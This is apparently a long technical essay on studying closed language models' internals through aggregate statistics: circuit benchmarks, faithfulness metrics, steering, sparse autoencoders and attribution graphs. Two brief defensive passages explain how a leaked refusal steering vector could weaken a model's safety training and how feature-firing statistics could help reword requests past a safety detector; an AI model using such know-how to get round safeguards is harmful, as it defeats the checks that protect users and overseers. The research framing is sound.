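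Each decision in this loop is made by comparing two averages, so the whole search can run as one remote job. ACDC does not explain what the surviving components do. Conmy and colleagues left that to people, though software agents can attempt it too. The finished circuit is awkward to release because a list of its connections discloses the architecture, much as a layer-by-head table does. The provider could keep the list private and release the circuit's relative size and faithfulness, with a code name for each important head so that the researcher can refer to it in later jobs.

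### Benchmark results

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the main benchmark for these methods. They define

faithfulness = (m of circuit − m of empty circuit) ÷ (m of full model − m of empty circuit)

where the empty circuit has every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and a score above 1 means that it favours the right answer more strongly than the model does. Because faithfulness depends on a circuit's size, the benchmark combines results from circuits of many sizes into two scores. One rewards a method for finding components that help with the task. The other is roughly the average distance from a faithfulness of 1, so lower is better.

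Random circuits got about 0.7 on that second score. Attribution patching with integrated gradients, the best method overall, got between 0.01 and 0.04 on the indirect-object task in four models, and 0.22 on hard school science questions in Llama. Llama was the largest model tested, with 8 billion parameters, so the benchmark provides little evidence about circuits in the largest closed models.

Exact patching did not always outperform the estimates. On the indirect-object task, it scored 0.02 in GPT-2-small but 0.49 in a small Qwen model. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain part of the difference. They also note that testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many are removed together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies this problem in an idealised case. A general cubic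 formula in two activations has ten coefficients, and patching one activation at a time leaves the equivalent of three undetermined. With five activations, it leaves 40 of 56 undetermined. A remote job can patch two places together, so this limit comes from the usual experiment, not from returning only summaries.

The benchmark already works much like research from summary statistics. Researchers upload their circuits, a server scores them on prompts nobody outside can see, and only the scores come back. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition run this way, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The gains were mostly small. Combining several methods improved the score on multiple-choice questions in Qwen from 0.05 to 0.04, where lower is better. Another entry did well on most tasks but scored 0.45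 on the same kind of question in Llama, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching.

The more faithful of two circuits can do worse on new prompts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran several discovery methods 30 times per task and compared circuits of the same size from the same method. In the pairs from one method where the more faithful circuit did worse, it trailed by an average of 11.75 percentage points. A remote researcher should therefore ask for performance on held-out prompts as well as faithfulness. Most search algorithms still don't guarantee faithfulness, as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out.

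### Effects that cancel

Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference on 50 prompts and subtracts 2 on another 50. Its average effect is zero, the same as that of a head that does nothing. A search that ranks heads by average effect would discard both. Other summaries can tell them apart:

| Head | Effect on 100 prompts | Mean | Variance | Positive / negative | 10th and 90th percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
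| Idle | 0 on all | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Split | +2 on the first 50, −2 on the rest | 0 | 4 | 50 / 50 | −2 and +2 |
| Mirror | −2 on the first 50, +2 on the rest | 0 | 4 | 50 / 50 | −2 and +2 |
| Rare | +10 on 2, −10 on 2, 0 on 96 | 0 | 4 | 2 / 2 | 0 and 0 |

Variance separates the idle head from the other three, while sign counts and percentiles separate the rare head from the split and mirror heads. Real effects are never exactly zero, so the job should count only effects above some minimum size. A strict release check might suppress the rare head's counts, because each covers just two prompts. Running 10,000 prompts would solve this, since the same rates would give counts of 200.

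The split head and its mirror have the same statistics in the table, though they have opposite effects on every prompt. The job could release the correlation between their effects, which is −1, but the researcher still would not know what the first 50 prompts have in common. If the researcher has labelled the prompts by, say, the order of the names, the job can release an average for each label. An average of +2 for one order and −2 for the other would show that the head's effect depends on name order. If the cause is something nobody labelled, the researcher knows only that the head does two different things.

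Unstable signs are common. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, scored connections on ten samples of the data. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2-small, 9.1 per cent of connections had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others. For multiple-choice questions in Qwen, the figure was 6.5 per cent. Some of these signs may change only because the connections have tiny effects and noisy scores.

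Nikankin and colleagues treated instability as evidence of noise and tried keeping only connections with a consistent sign. This filter would also remove the split head. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2-small, it raised the score for finding helpful components from 2.93 to 3.19 but more than doubled the distance from the full model, from 0.041 to 0.097. That distance rose from 0.025 to 0.285 in Qwen but fell in Gemma. In GPT-2-small and Qwen, at least, the filter seems to have removed connections that the full model relies on.

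### Faithful on average

The 87 per cent score for the indirect-object circuit also depends on the method of measurement. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied three choices: whether to ablate whole heads or single connections, whether to use mean or resample ablation, and whether to ablate at every token or only at those outside the circuit. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent and others below zero.

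Even the order of the arithmetic changed the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then took the ratio. Miller and colleagues got much higher figures when they calculated a ratio for each prompt and averaged those. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. The ratio of the averages is 85 per cent, but the average of the ratios (75 and 500 per cent) is 288 per cent. A prompt on which the full model's logit difference is close to zero can dominate the average of the ratios.

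Miller and colleagues found a wide spread between prompts, with some outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. A remote job could show this by releasing only the quartiles and the average. The researcher should also fix the ablation method in advance, since it partly determines what is being tested. Zero ablation tests for everything the model needs to produce the right name, including what makes it produce a name at all, which mean ablation over similar sentences does not test.

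uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the worst cases. For each of three published circuits, they combined 1,000 normal prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones and measured the KL divergence between circuit and model on all million pairs.

| Circuit | Mean | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
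| Later year | 2.09 | 4.63 | 5.31 |

The maximum comes from a single pair, so an aggregate-only rule would block it. The 99.9th percentile has about 1,000 pairs above it and could pass. The test was harsher than the tests in the original studies, because the corrupted sentence could differ in its objects and places as well as its names. This may have raised all the figures.

To explain the failures, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso read the ten worst pairs for each circuit. Many of the indirect-object failures involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that romantic sentences activate parts of the model outside the circuit. For the circuit that predicts the next parameter in Python documentation, seven of the ten pairs shared one corrupted prompt, which contained the parameter name "file".

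A remote researcher could not read those pairs but might have found both patterns anyway. The indirect-object sentences used only eight objects, so the job could release the average divergence for each object, and "kiss" and "necklace" would probably stand out. The job could also release these averages for every slot in a template, so no one would need to guess which slot mattered. Natural text has no slots, so the researcher would again depend on labels chosen in advance.

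### Circuits that change with the sample

Méloux and colleagues measured how stable circuits are. In GPT-2-small, the exact effect of a connection typically varied across prompts by about half its mean. With attribution patching, the variation often exceeded the mean. They then drew 100 new datasets from each original one, with some prompts repeated and others missing, and used each new dataset to search for a circuit. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of shared connections by the number in either circuit. The average was 0.56, about what two 100-connection circuits would score if they shared 72.

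Changing the settings could matter more. For the later-year task in a small Llama model, two versions of the same method produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections, with only 3 in common. Their error rates were 20 and 19 per cent, so an outsider who saw only those rates would think the two searches had found similar circuits.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. This test would suit remote work well because the job can compare the circuits internally and release one number. It would take 100 times as much computing as a single search, so the provider would have to agree to supply it.

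Resampling does not reveal that a dataset contains two different mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. A circuit found on the mixture in Llama had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as circuits found on each task alone. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so averaging had merged two mechanisms into one circuit that scored well on both tasks.

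Circuits can also differ within one task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by changing the sentence structure or the number of people, and tested whether a circuit for one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), Franco, Tassis and colleagues likewise found that circuits for individual indirect-object prompts fall into clusters, each with a different way of identifying the right name.

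Rai and colleagues address this by grouping the prompts before averaging. Their program scores every connection on every prompt, clusters prompts with similar scores and finds a circuit for each cluster. In the seven cases where neither circuit transferred, the clusters mostly separated the two variants. In the other cases the method was not consistently better than splitting the data at random.

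All those scores can stay on the provider's machines. The job could release the number of clusters, the faithfulness of each circuit on each cluster, and how the researcher's labels are distributed across the clusters. A cluster that matches no label is harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues say someone must inspect its examples or interpret its circuit.

### Tests with a one-number verdict

Some tests check a complete explanation and return a single number. An interchange intervention, for example, compares the model with a simple program meant to describe it. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a program that adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. On 17 + 25 it carries a 1 and gets 42. If that carry is replaced with the 0 carried in 30 + 47, the program gets 32. The researcher makes the same swap in the model, using the part of an activation that supposedly stores the carry,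 and checks whether the model also answers 32. The score is the fraction of input pairs on which the program and model agree after the swap.

Poorly chosen pairs inflate this score. With random digits, the two sums have the same carry about half the time, and the program then predicts no change. A part of the activation that does nothing would therefore score about 50 per cent. The researcher should ask for a separate score on pairs with different carries. The benchmark also drops every prompt that the model gets wrong, so its scores give no information about how the model makes mistakes.

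An incomplete explanation can also score highly. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained small models to match known programs. They found that a model could pass on every part linked to the program while other parts still influenced its answers. They added a second test, which swaps the activations of the unlinked parts and checks that the answer stays the same. A remote job can easily return the scores from both tests.

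Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, is a stricter test. The researcher states what information each component uses, then replaces the component's activation with one from a random prompt that matches on that information. For example, if a head supposedly uses only the position of the repeated name, its activation can come from any sentence with the repetition in the same place. The result is the share of the model's performance that remains after these replacements.

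The full test follows every path through the model separately, and Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Even GPT-2-small has roughly 10¹⁷ paths if each head counts as one step, so researchers have to simplify. The result can also mislead, because an explanation that makes the model better on half the prompts and worse on the other half can leave average performance unchanged. A vague explanation also passes easily. If it claims that a component uses everything in the prompt, there is almost nothing to swap. The job should therefore release the spread of performance across prompts and some measure of how specific the explanation is.

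### Steering

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations while it writes. To study refusals, a researcher could take the mean activation on 500 requests that the model refuses and subtract the mean on 500 that it answers. If v is this difference and x is the normal activation, the steered activation is

x + αv

where α sets the strength. The job could generate 1,000 replies at each of several strengths and release the refusal rates. A rise from 4 to 70 per cent as α increases would be good evidence that the direction influences refusal, especially if a random vector of the same length has little effect.

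These rates are ordinary summaries, but a person or a program has to grade the replies. A simple program might count any reply without a phrase like "I can't help" as an answer. If strong steering in the other direction makes the model produce nonsense, the program would count zero refusals. Anyone who read a few replies would notice the mistake, but a remote researcher can't read them, and the provider's ordinary interface does not offer steered text. The job should therefore also measure how coherent the replies are and whether the steered model can still answer unrelated questions.

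Releasing the steering vector requires a separate decision because the vector, like a probe's weights, is a direction in the model's activation space. Someone who later stole the model could use the vector to weaken the model's safety training. The researcher does not need a copy, because the provider can store the vector under a name and let later jobs apply it or change its strength.

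## Sparse features: how often they fire, how good they are and what they mean

Probing, patching and steering usually start from a property the researcher has already chosen, such as truth or refusal. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks activations into thousands of features that the researcher did not choose and must then interpret. Statistics on how often features fire easily comply with an aggregate-only rule. Interpreting the features under such a rule is harder, because researchers usually do it by reading the passages on which each feature fires.

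### From an activation to a few features

Suppose the provider has already trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on a residual stream that is 8,192 numbers wide. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard equations. For an activation x, the autoencoder calculates

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list h has one entry per feature, and a feature "fires" when its entry is above zero. Each column of W_D is one feature's direction in the residual stream, so x̂ rebuilds the activation as a constant plus a sum of directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature fired. Training minimises the average of

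loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second, λ times the sum of the entries of h, pushes most entries to zero. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. For example, TopK keeps only the k largest entries. Matryoshka autoencoders learn broad and narrow features together by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones.

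The method assumes that a model represents more concepts than it has coordinates by giving each concept a direction and using only a few directions at a time. If so, the learned directions might match the model's concepts, but the loss doesn't require them to.

### Statistics that can leave

| Statistic | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Firing frequency | How common a feature is in a particular set of texts |
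| Histogram of frequencies | How many features never fire, or fire almost always |
| Average number of active features | How sparse the description is |
| Reconstruction error | How much of the activations the features leave out |
| Loss recovered | How much the omitted part matters to the model's predictions |
| Co-occurrence counts | Which features tend to fire together |
| Differences in frequency | Which features change between datasets or model versions |

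The average number of active features per token, usually written L0, equals the sum of the features' firing frequencies. With an L0 of 80 and 65,536 features, the average feature fires on about 0.12 per cent of tokens.

A feature that never fires is called dead, but whether a feature fires depends on the texts used to test it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) tested an autoencoder with 131,000 features on 10 million tokens of web text, and 15 per cent of the features never fired. On a dataset closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1 per cent never fired. A researcher who sees a frequency of zero should test the feature on other texts before concluding that it does nothing.

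Loss recovered measures what happens when the model continues its computation from x̂ instead of x:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) ÷ (H − H₀)

H is the model's normal prediction loss, H* its loss with the reconstruction and H₀ its loss with the activation set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.2 and 12, the score is 0.98. The score is nearly perfect because zeroing a whole layer raises the loss so much. The reconstruction still raises the loss by 0.2, which lowers the probability the model gives to the right next token by about 18 per cent (as a geometric mean). A researcher should ask for all three losses as well as the score.

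Co-occurrence counts can become a very large release, since 65,536 features form more than 2.1 billion pairs. A job can search them internally and return only the strongest associations. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, rank pairs by normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log[p(i, j) ÷ (p(i) × p(j))] ÷ −log p(i, j)

Here p(i) is the share of documents in which feature i fires, and p(i, j) is the share in which both fire. The result is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that always fire together. If each feature fires in 1 per cent of documents and both fire in 0.5 per cent, the result is 0.74.

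Jiang and colleagues looked for pairs of features with a high score but dissimilar labels, which removes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet". In a set of internet comments, features for offensive language co-occurred with features for race, gender and religion. The method also recovered associations that they had planted in 10 of 1,000 texts, but a release check that suppressed counts of ten or fewer would have hidden these. In another dataset, features for questions and answers co-occurred with features for software. They had to read the texts to learn that this was because many came from the programming forum StackExchange.

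They also compared datasets by subtracting firing frequencies. They fed answers from Grok-4 and nine other leading models through Llama 3.3 70B and looked for features that fired in a larger share of Grok-4's answers than of the other models'. The results suggested that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often. A language model then checked every answer and found a difference of 20 percentage points. Because the features came from Llama, the finding is about Grok-4's text and not its internals.

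Comparing two versions of a closed model is harder if each has its own autoencoder. *Med-SegLens* (2026) notes that feature numbering is arbitrary, so feature 500 in one has no connection to feature 500 in the other. The job first has to match the features, and *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) points out that matching by direction, by firing pattern or by effect on the output can give different answers. Running one autoencoder on both versions is simpler. The job should then return the reconstruction error for each version, since a feature might fire less in the new version only because an autoencoder trained on the old one no longer fits.

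### Scores for a whole dictionary

A researcher could use SAEBench to test a provider's autoencoder before relying on it. SAEBench has eight metrics, all of which return numbers that could pass a release check. Karvonen and colleagues used it on more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, trained on two small open models. Better reconstruction did not reliably mean better features. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed activations slightly worse than some other designs but were better at keeping separate concepts in separate features. No sparsity level was best for everything, though an L0 of 50 to 150 was a reasonable compromise.

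Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the suite's current evaluations. Running each one five times on the same autoencoder, with only the random seed changed, gave the smallest difference between two single runs that means anything:

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a labelled property from five features, over 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
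| Editing one fact about an entity without changing others | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated labelling | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Removing a false association from a probe (10 features) | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Damaging one probe but not related ones (50 features) | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last two metrics have a worse problem than noise. In tests that removed 500 features instead of 10 or 50, their scores fell as the autoencoder trained, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better. Chanin advises against using either metric. Even the good metrics had trouble with small differences, and only 7 of 34 measurements reliably distinguished four variants of the Matryoshka design. A remote researcher can use these scores to reject a bad dictionary, but a gap of 0.01 is weak evidence that one dictionary is better than another.

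None of this shows whether the features are the model's real ones, because nobody has a list of those. With artificial data, researchers know the real features in advance. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four sparse autoencoder designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, offer a larger artificial benchmark with correlated and nested features, because they consider tests on real models too noisy to compare designs.

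The bias towards common features matters for safety research because an autoencoder may have no feature for a rare behaviour, such as deliberate deception, even if the model represents it.

### Reading the strongest passages

To find out what a feature means, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model, collect the ten or twenty passages on which the feature fires most strongly, and read them with the tokens it fires on highlighted. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) includes many such lists. For one feature in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the top three passages all contain the phrase "Economic Development", and the feature fires on "Development". An automatic label for it mentions economic concepts, business, growth, progress and improvement, but the passages suggest that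 the feature is much narrower.

Like a list of a probe's top examples, these lists break an aggregate-only rule. The passages that activate a feature most strongly can also be unrepresentative. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations based only on these passages tend to describe them precisely but fail to cover passages with weaker activations. Sampling evenly across all activation strengths sometimes gave explanations too broad to be useful.

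### Testing a guess by counting

A researcher who already has a guess can test it without reading anything. Suppose they think that a feature responds to names of medicines. They supply 10 million tokens of text and a program that marks the 12,000 tokens belonging to such names. The job returns four counts:

| | Medicine name | Anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Feature does not fire | 3,000 | 9,987,000 |

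The feature fires on 10,000 tokens, of which 9,000 are in medicine names, so its precision is 90 per cent. There are 12,000 tokens in medicine names altogether, so its recall is 75 per cent. A feature that fired on 10,000 tokens at random would hit only about 12 in medicine names, so the guess is clearly at least partly right. All four counts are large enough to pass any reasonable release check.

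The researcher can confirm a guess with these counts but could not have derived it from them. The counts also don't show what the other 1,000 tokens are. They could be vitamins, pesticides or noise, and the researcher can test each of these with another count. For simple features, the job can return the most common tokens on which the feature fires, as long as each count is above the minimum. If "aspirin" and "insulin" headed the list, the researcher would think of medicines straight away. This does not work for a feature that responds to context, such as sarcasm, because its most common tokens would be ordinary words.

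Feature absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over some of a broader one's cases, could explain the missing quarter of medicine names. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a feature for words starting with S might fire on 95 per cent of them and miss an arbitrary 5 per cent, which other features handle. *DECODE* (2026) warns that tests of one feature at a time miss this, since each feature looks sound by itself. To check for absorption, the job can count how often each of the other features fires on the 3,000 missed tokens. If one of them fires on 2,500 of these and almost nowhere else, the two features probably share the concept.

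Searching the whole dictionary for a medicine feature creates a multiple-testing problem. With 65,536 features, a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would pass about 3,300 by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) argues that most of the common ways of validating features do not control for this. The remedy, as with choosing a probe's layer, is to select the feature on one part of the texts and test it on another.

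*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) found that ranking features by how often they fire selected those that are always on, whose top token was "the". Ranking by enrichment, which is a feature's precision divided by the class's share of all tokens, can instead favour features that almost never fire. The medicine feature has an enrichment of 0.9 ÷ 0.0012 = 750, but a feature that fired exactly three times, on the only three occurrences of some rare word, would have an enrichment of 3.3 million for that word. Requiring a minimum number of firings, which a release check would probably do anyway, removes such features.

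Matched pairs give a more controlled test. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues built pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute and measured whether the feature for that attribute changed (*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, 2026). A researcher could test a medicine feature the same way, using sentences such as "She took the aspirin" and "She took the sugar", and measure the share of pairs in which the feature fires only on the medicine.

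### Automatic labels and their scores

Language models can read the passages instead of people. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation. It then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

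Paulo and colleagues made this cheaper for features:

1. The program records where each feature fires in 10 million tokens.
2. A language model reads 40 short passages in which the feature fires and writes an explanation.
3. A scoring model sees the explanation and a mixture of passages, and decides which ones make the feature fire. This is called detection. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the model decides whether they are the right ones.

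Newer protocols for testing explanations are stricter. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate articles for explaining and testing, and two models that test each other's explanations. It also tests on passages where the feature does not fire but one with a similar direction does. An explanation such as "medical terms" might pass a test against random text but fail against passages about surgery where the feature does not fire.

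The whole procedure can run on the provider's machines, with a labelling model installed next to the closed one. An average score over many features can leave like any other statistic. It is harder to decide whether the explanation itself can leave, because it is based on 40 passages but could quote one of them. A researcher can also submit their own explanation and have the scoring model judge the passages against it. This extends count-based tests to classes that a simple program can't mark, such as sarcasm. Agents can go further by forming and revising their own guesses.

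Scores for individual features are much less reliable than averages. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the texts, the random sample of passages, the explaining model and the wording of the explanation. Together, these choices affected scores more than the design of the autoencoder did. For the correlation score on a small Pythia model, the random sample alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variance and the design for less than 7 per cent. Average detection scores on that model ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four sets of texts. But on three of the four metrics tested, the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

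A remote researcher who asks for "the ten most interpretable features" may therefore get a nearly random selection. The job should score each feature on several samples and return the spread. Van der Ben and colleagues found that explanations stayed similar even when their scores changed a lot, so similar explanations don't guarantee stable scores.

### Describing a feature by its effects

Counts and passages describe what makes a feature fire. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, also look at what the feature does to the output. One of their methods needs no text. It multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest results. The other holds the feature at a high value while the model reads 32 random prompts,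 and lists the tokens whose scores change most on average.

These methods suit remote work unusually well because they can produce a guess without releasing a result on any single passage. The first list comes from the weights, so a provider might be more cautious about releasing it than the second, but naming 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes only about 620 bits. The second list comes from averages over about 1,000 token positions.

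The text that makes a feature fire can differ in meaning from the text the feature makes the model produce. One feature fires mainly on sentences about business competition and makes the model more likely to produce words about war, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues took a sample of 100 features and compared two descriptions of each by hand, one based on the passages where it fires and the other on its effect on the model's output. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the rest, either one description was more general than the other or the two combined into a fuller meaning.

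In a test of descriptions against outputs, a language model picked which of three sets of steered text matched a description, so guessing would score 33 per cent. For residual-stream features in a small Gemma model, descriptions based on top passages scored 49 per cent and those based on output tokens scored 55 to 57 per cent. Descriptions based on passages were better at predicting what makes a feature fire. There, descriptions from the two output methods combined trailed by only 3.5 points in Gemma, but by over 13 points for individual neurons in a Llama model. Descriptions based on all the sources together generally did best.

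The output methods also made some "dead" features fire. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the listed tokens to write new prompts for 1,850 features that had never fired in a public database, and 576 of them fired. Most of these needed only a start-of-text marker and one token, which is unlike normal text, so the features may still play little part in ordinary use.

### One neuron, three meanings

The passages that most activate a neuron or feature can share an obvious theme without showing what it responds to in general. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from BERT, an early language model from Google. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with dates. In novels, they were about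 people taking things out of briefcases and pockets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT. Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were random or the ones that most strongly activated a neuron or direction. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, compared with 14 per cent of the random sets. But a typical neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Both also found patterns in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions in BERT's activation space, about the same as for neurons.

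This happens largely because BERT places similar sentences close together and puts each dataset in its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and share a theme. In a different dataset, the furthest sentences are in another region and share a different theme.

The study examined neurons and a summary of each whole sentence rather than sparse features, and researchers developed sparse autoencoders partly because single neurons respond to unrelated things. The warning about top passages still applies to features, though. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets, which is easy with counts. If the medicine feature has a precision of 90 per cent on medical articles, 88 per cent on news and 15 per cent on computer code, the researcher knows that the label fails for code. The job should also run the same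 tests on random directions, with thresholds set so that they fire as often as the features.

### Good scores from a random network

Heap and colleagues tested whether automatic labelling scores depend on the model having learned anything. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, and others had random ones. As a control, they replaced each token's vector in the trained model with new random noise every time the token appeared. They used Llama 3.1 70B to explain 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder and to score the explanations.

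In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in smaller models. This fits with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated trained from random one-layer models. The main results use fuzzing, the metric that van der Ben and colleagues found least reliable, but detection gave similar results.

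Features from trained models may still be meaningful, as Heap and colleagues say. But even a random network gives each word its own consistent pattern, which an autoencoder can find. For one feature in an untrained model, the passages that activate it most strongly all contain "trainers", but the word refers variously to tennis coaches, training equipment and running shoes. The feature detects the word regardless of its meaning, so an explanation that names the word will score well.

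Heap and colleagues therefore also used entropy to measure how widely a feature's firing is spread across different tokens. A feature that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. The average rose in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features become more abstract, but stayed low in random models. High entropy alone proves little, since the noise control had it too. However, only trained models had features with both high entropy and good explanations. A remote job can return the share of features that have both.

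Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. This version scored close to a normally trained autoencoder on labelling (0.87 against 0.90), predicting properties from single features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

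That version is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to almost any other direction. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training had plenty of room to find something meaningful. Versions with completely fixed components did worse, explaining about 60 per cent of the variance in one test, compared with 85 per cent for normal training. When the random part was the encoder, which decides when a feature fires, only about 30 per cent of features had a labelling score above 0.7. But even the fixed versions did fairly well on some tests, so a score means little without a baseline.

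The provider of a closed model would have to build these baselines, because they require training another autoencoder. A control that needs less compute is to measure how well the current token alone predicts whether a feature fires. If a list of 20 words predicts it almost perfectly, the feature may add no information beyond the text itself.

### Releasing only the passage numbers

When the researcher supplied the texts, the provider does not need to send any text back. If the researcher has numbered 100,000 passages, a list of the 20 on which a feature fires most strongly is just 20 numbers. An unordered list contains

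log₂(100,000 choose 20) ≈ 271 bits

The researcher can look up the passages and read them as if they were studying an open model.

Even without the text, the list is a per-example output. Lists for all 65,536 features would contain about 17.8 million bits, the same amount as 136 raw activations, but a provider could stay far below that by allowing only a few hundred features per project.

Firing statistics could also help someone evade safety checks. If a feature helps detect dangerous requests, someone who learns which of their prompts made it fire could keep rewording a request until the feature no longer fired. The provider could exclude such features, limit how many sets of passages a researcher may submit, or release the numbers only for texts that both sides fixed in advance.

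Under a strict rule, the researcher could divide the passages into fixed, non-overlapping groups of 50 and receive the firing rate for each group. If the passages are grouped by a natural division, such as source or topic, the highest rates show which kinds of text to examine. A group of 50 is small enough to read, though the researcher would have to guess which passages made the feature fire. The passages should come from several kinds of text, or neuron 221 could still look as if it detects questions about songs.

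## Analyses of single prompts and of the weights

An aggregate-only rule causes the most trouble when researchers want to know why a model gave a particular answer or how its weights carry out a computation. With a single answer, there is nothing to average over. Weights do not depend on the prompt, so requiring a minimum number of prompts does not protect them.

### Building an attribution graph

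An attribution graph is a diagram showing which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Circuit Tracing*. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from their employer, Anthropic. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin".

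The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward networks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. Replacing the feed-forward networks with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" whose steps are easier to interpret. For a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts.

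That is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so they correct the replacement separately for each prompt. The code runs the original model, measures what the transcoder misses at each layer and token, and adds the difference back as a fixed error term. It also holds the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from that run. The corrected replacement gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and features now influence each other in a simple way:

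edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The graph has nodes for the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature fires if this total exceeds a threshold. Suppose (with invented figures) that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. If a "capital" feature contributes 1.0 and another feature contributes −0.3, the total input to "say Austin" is 1.9.

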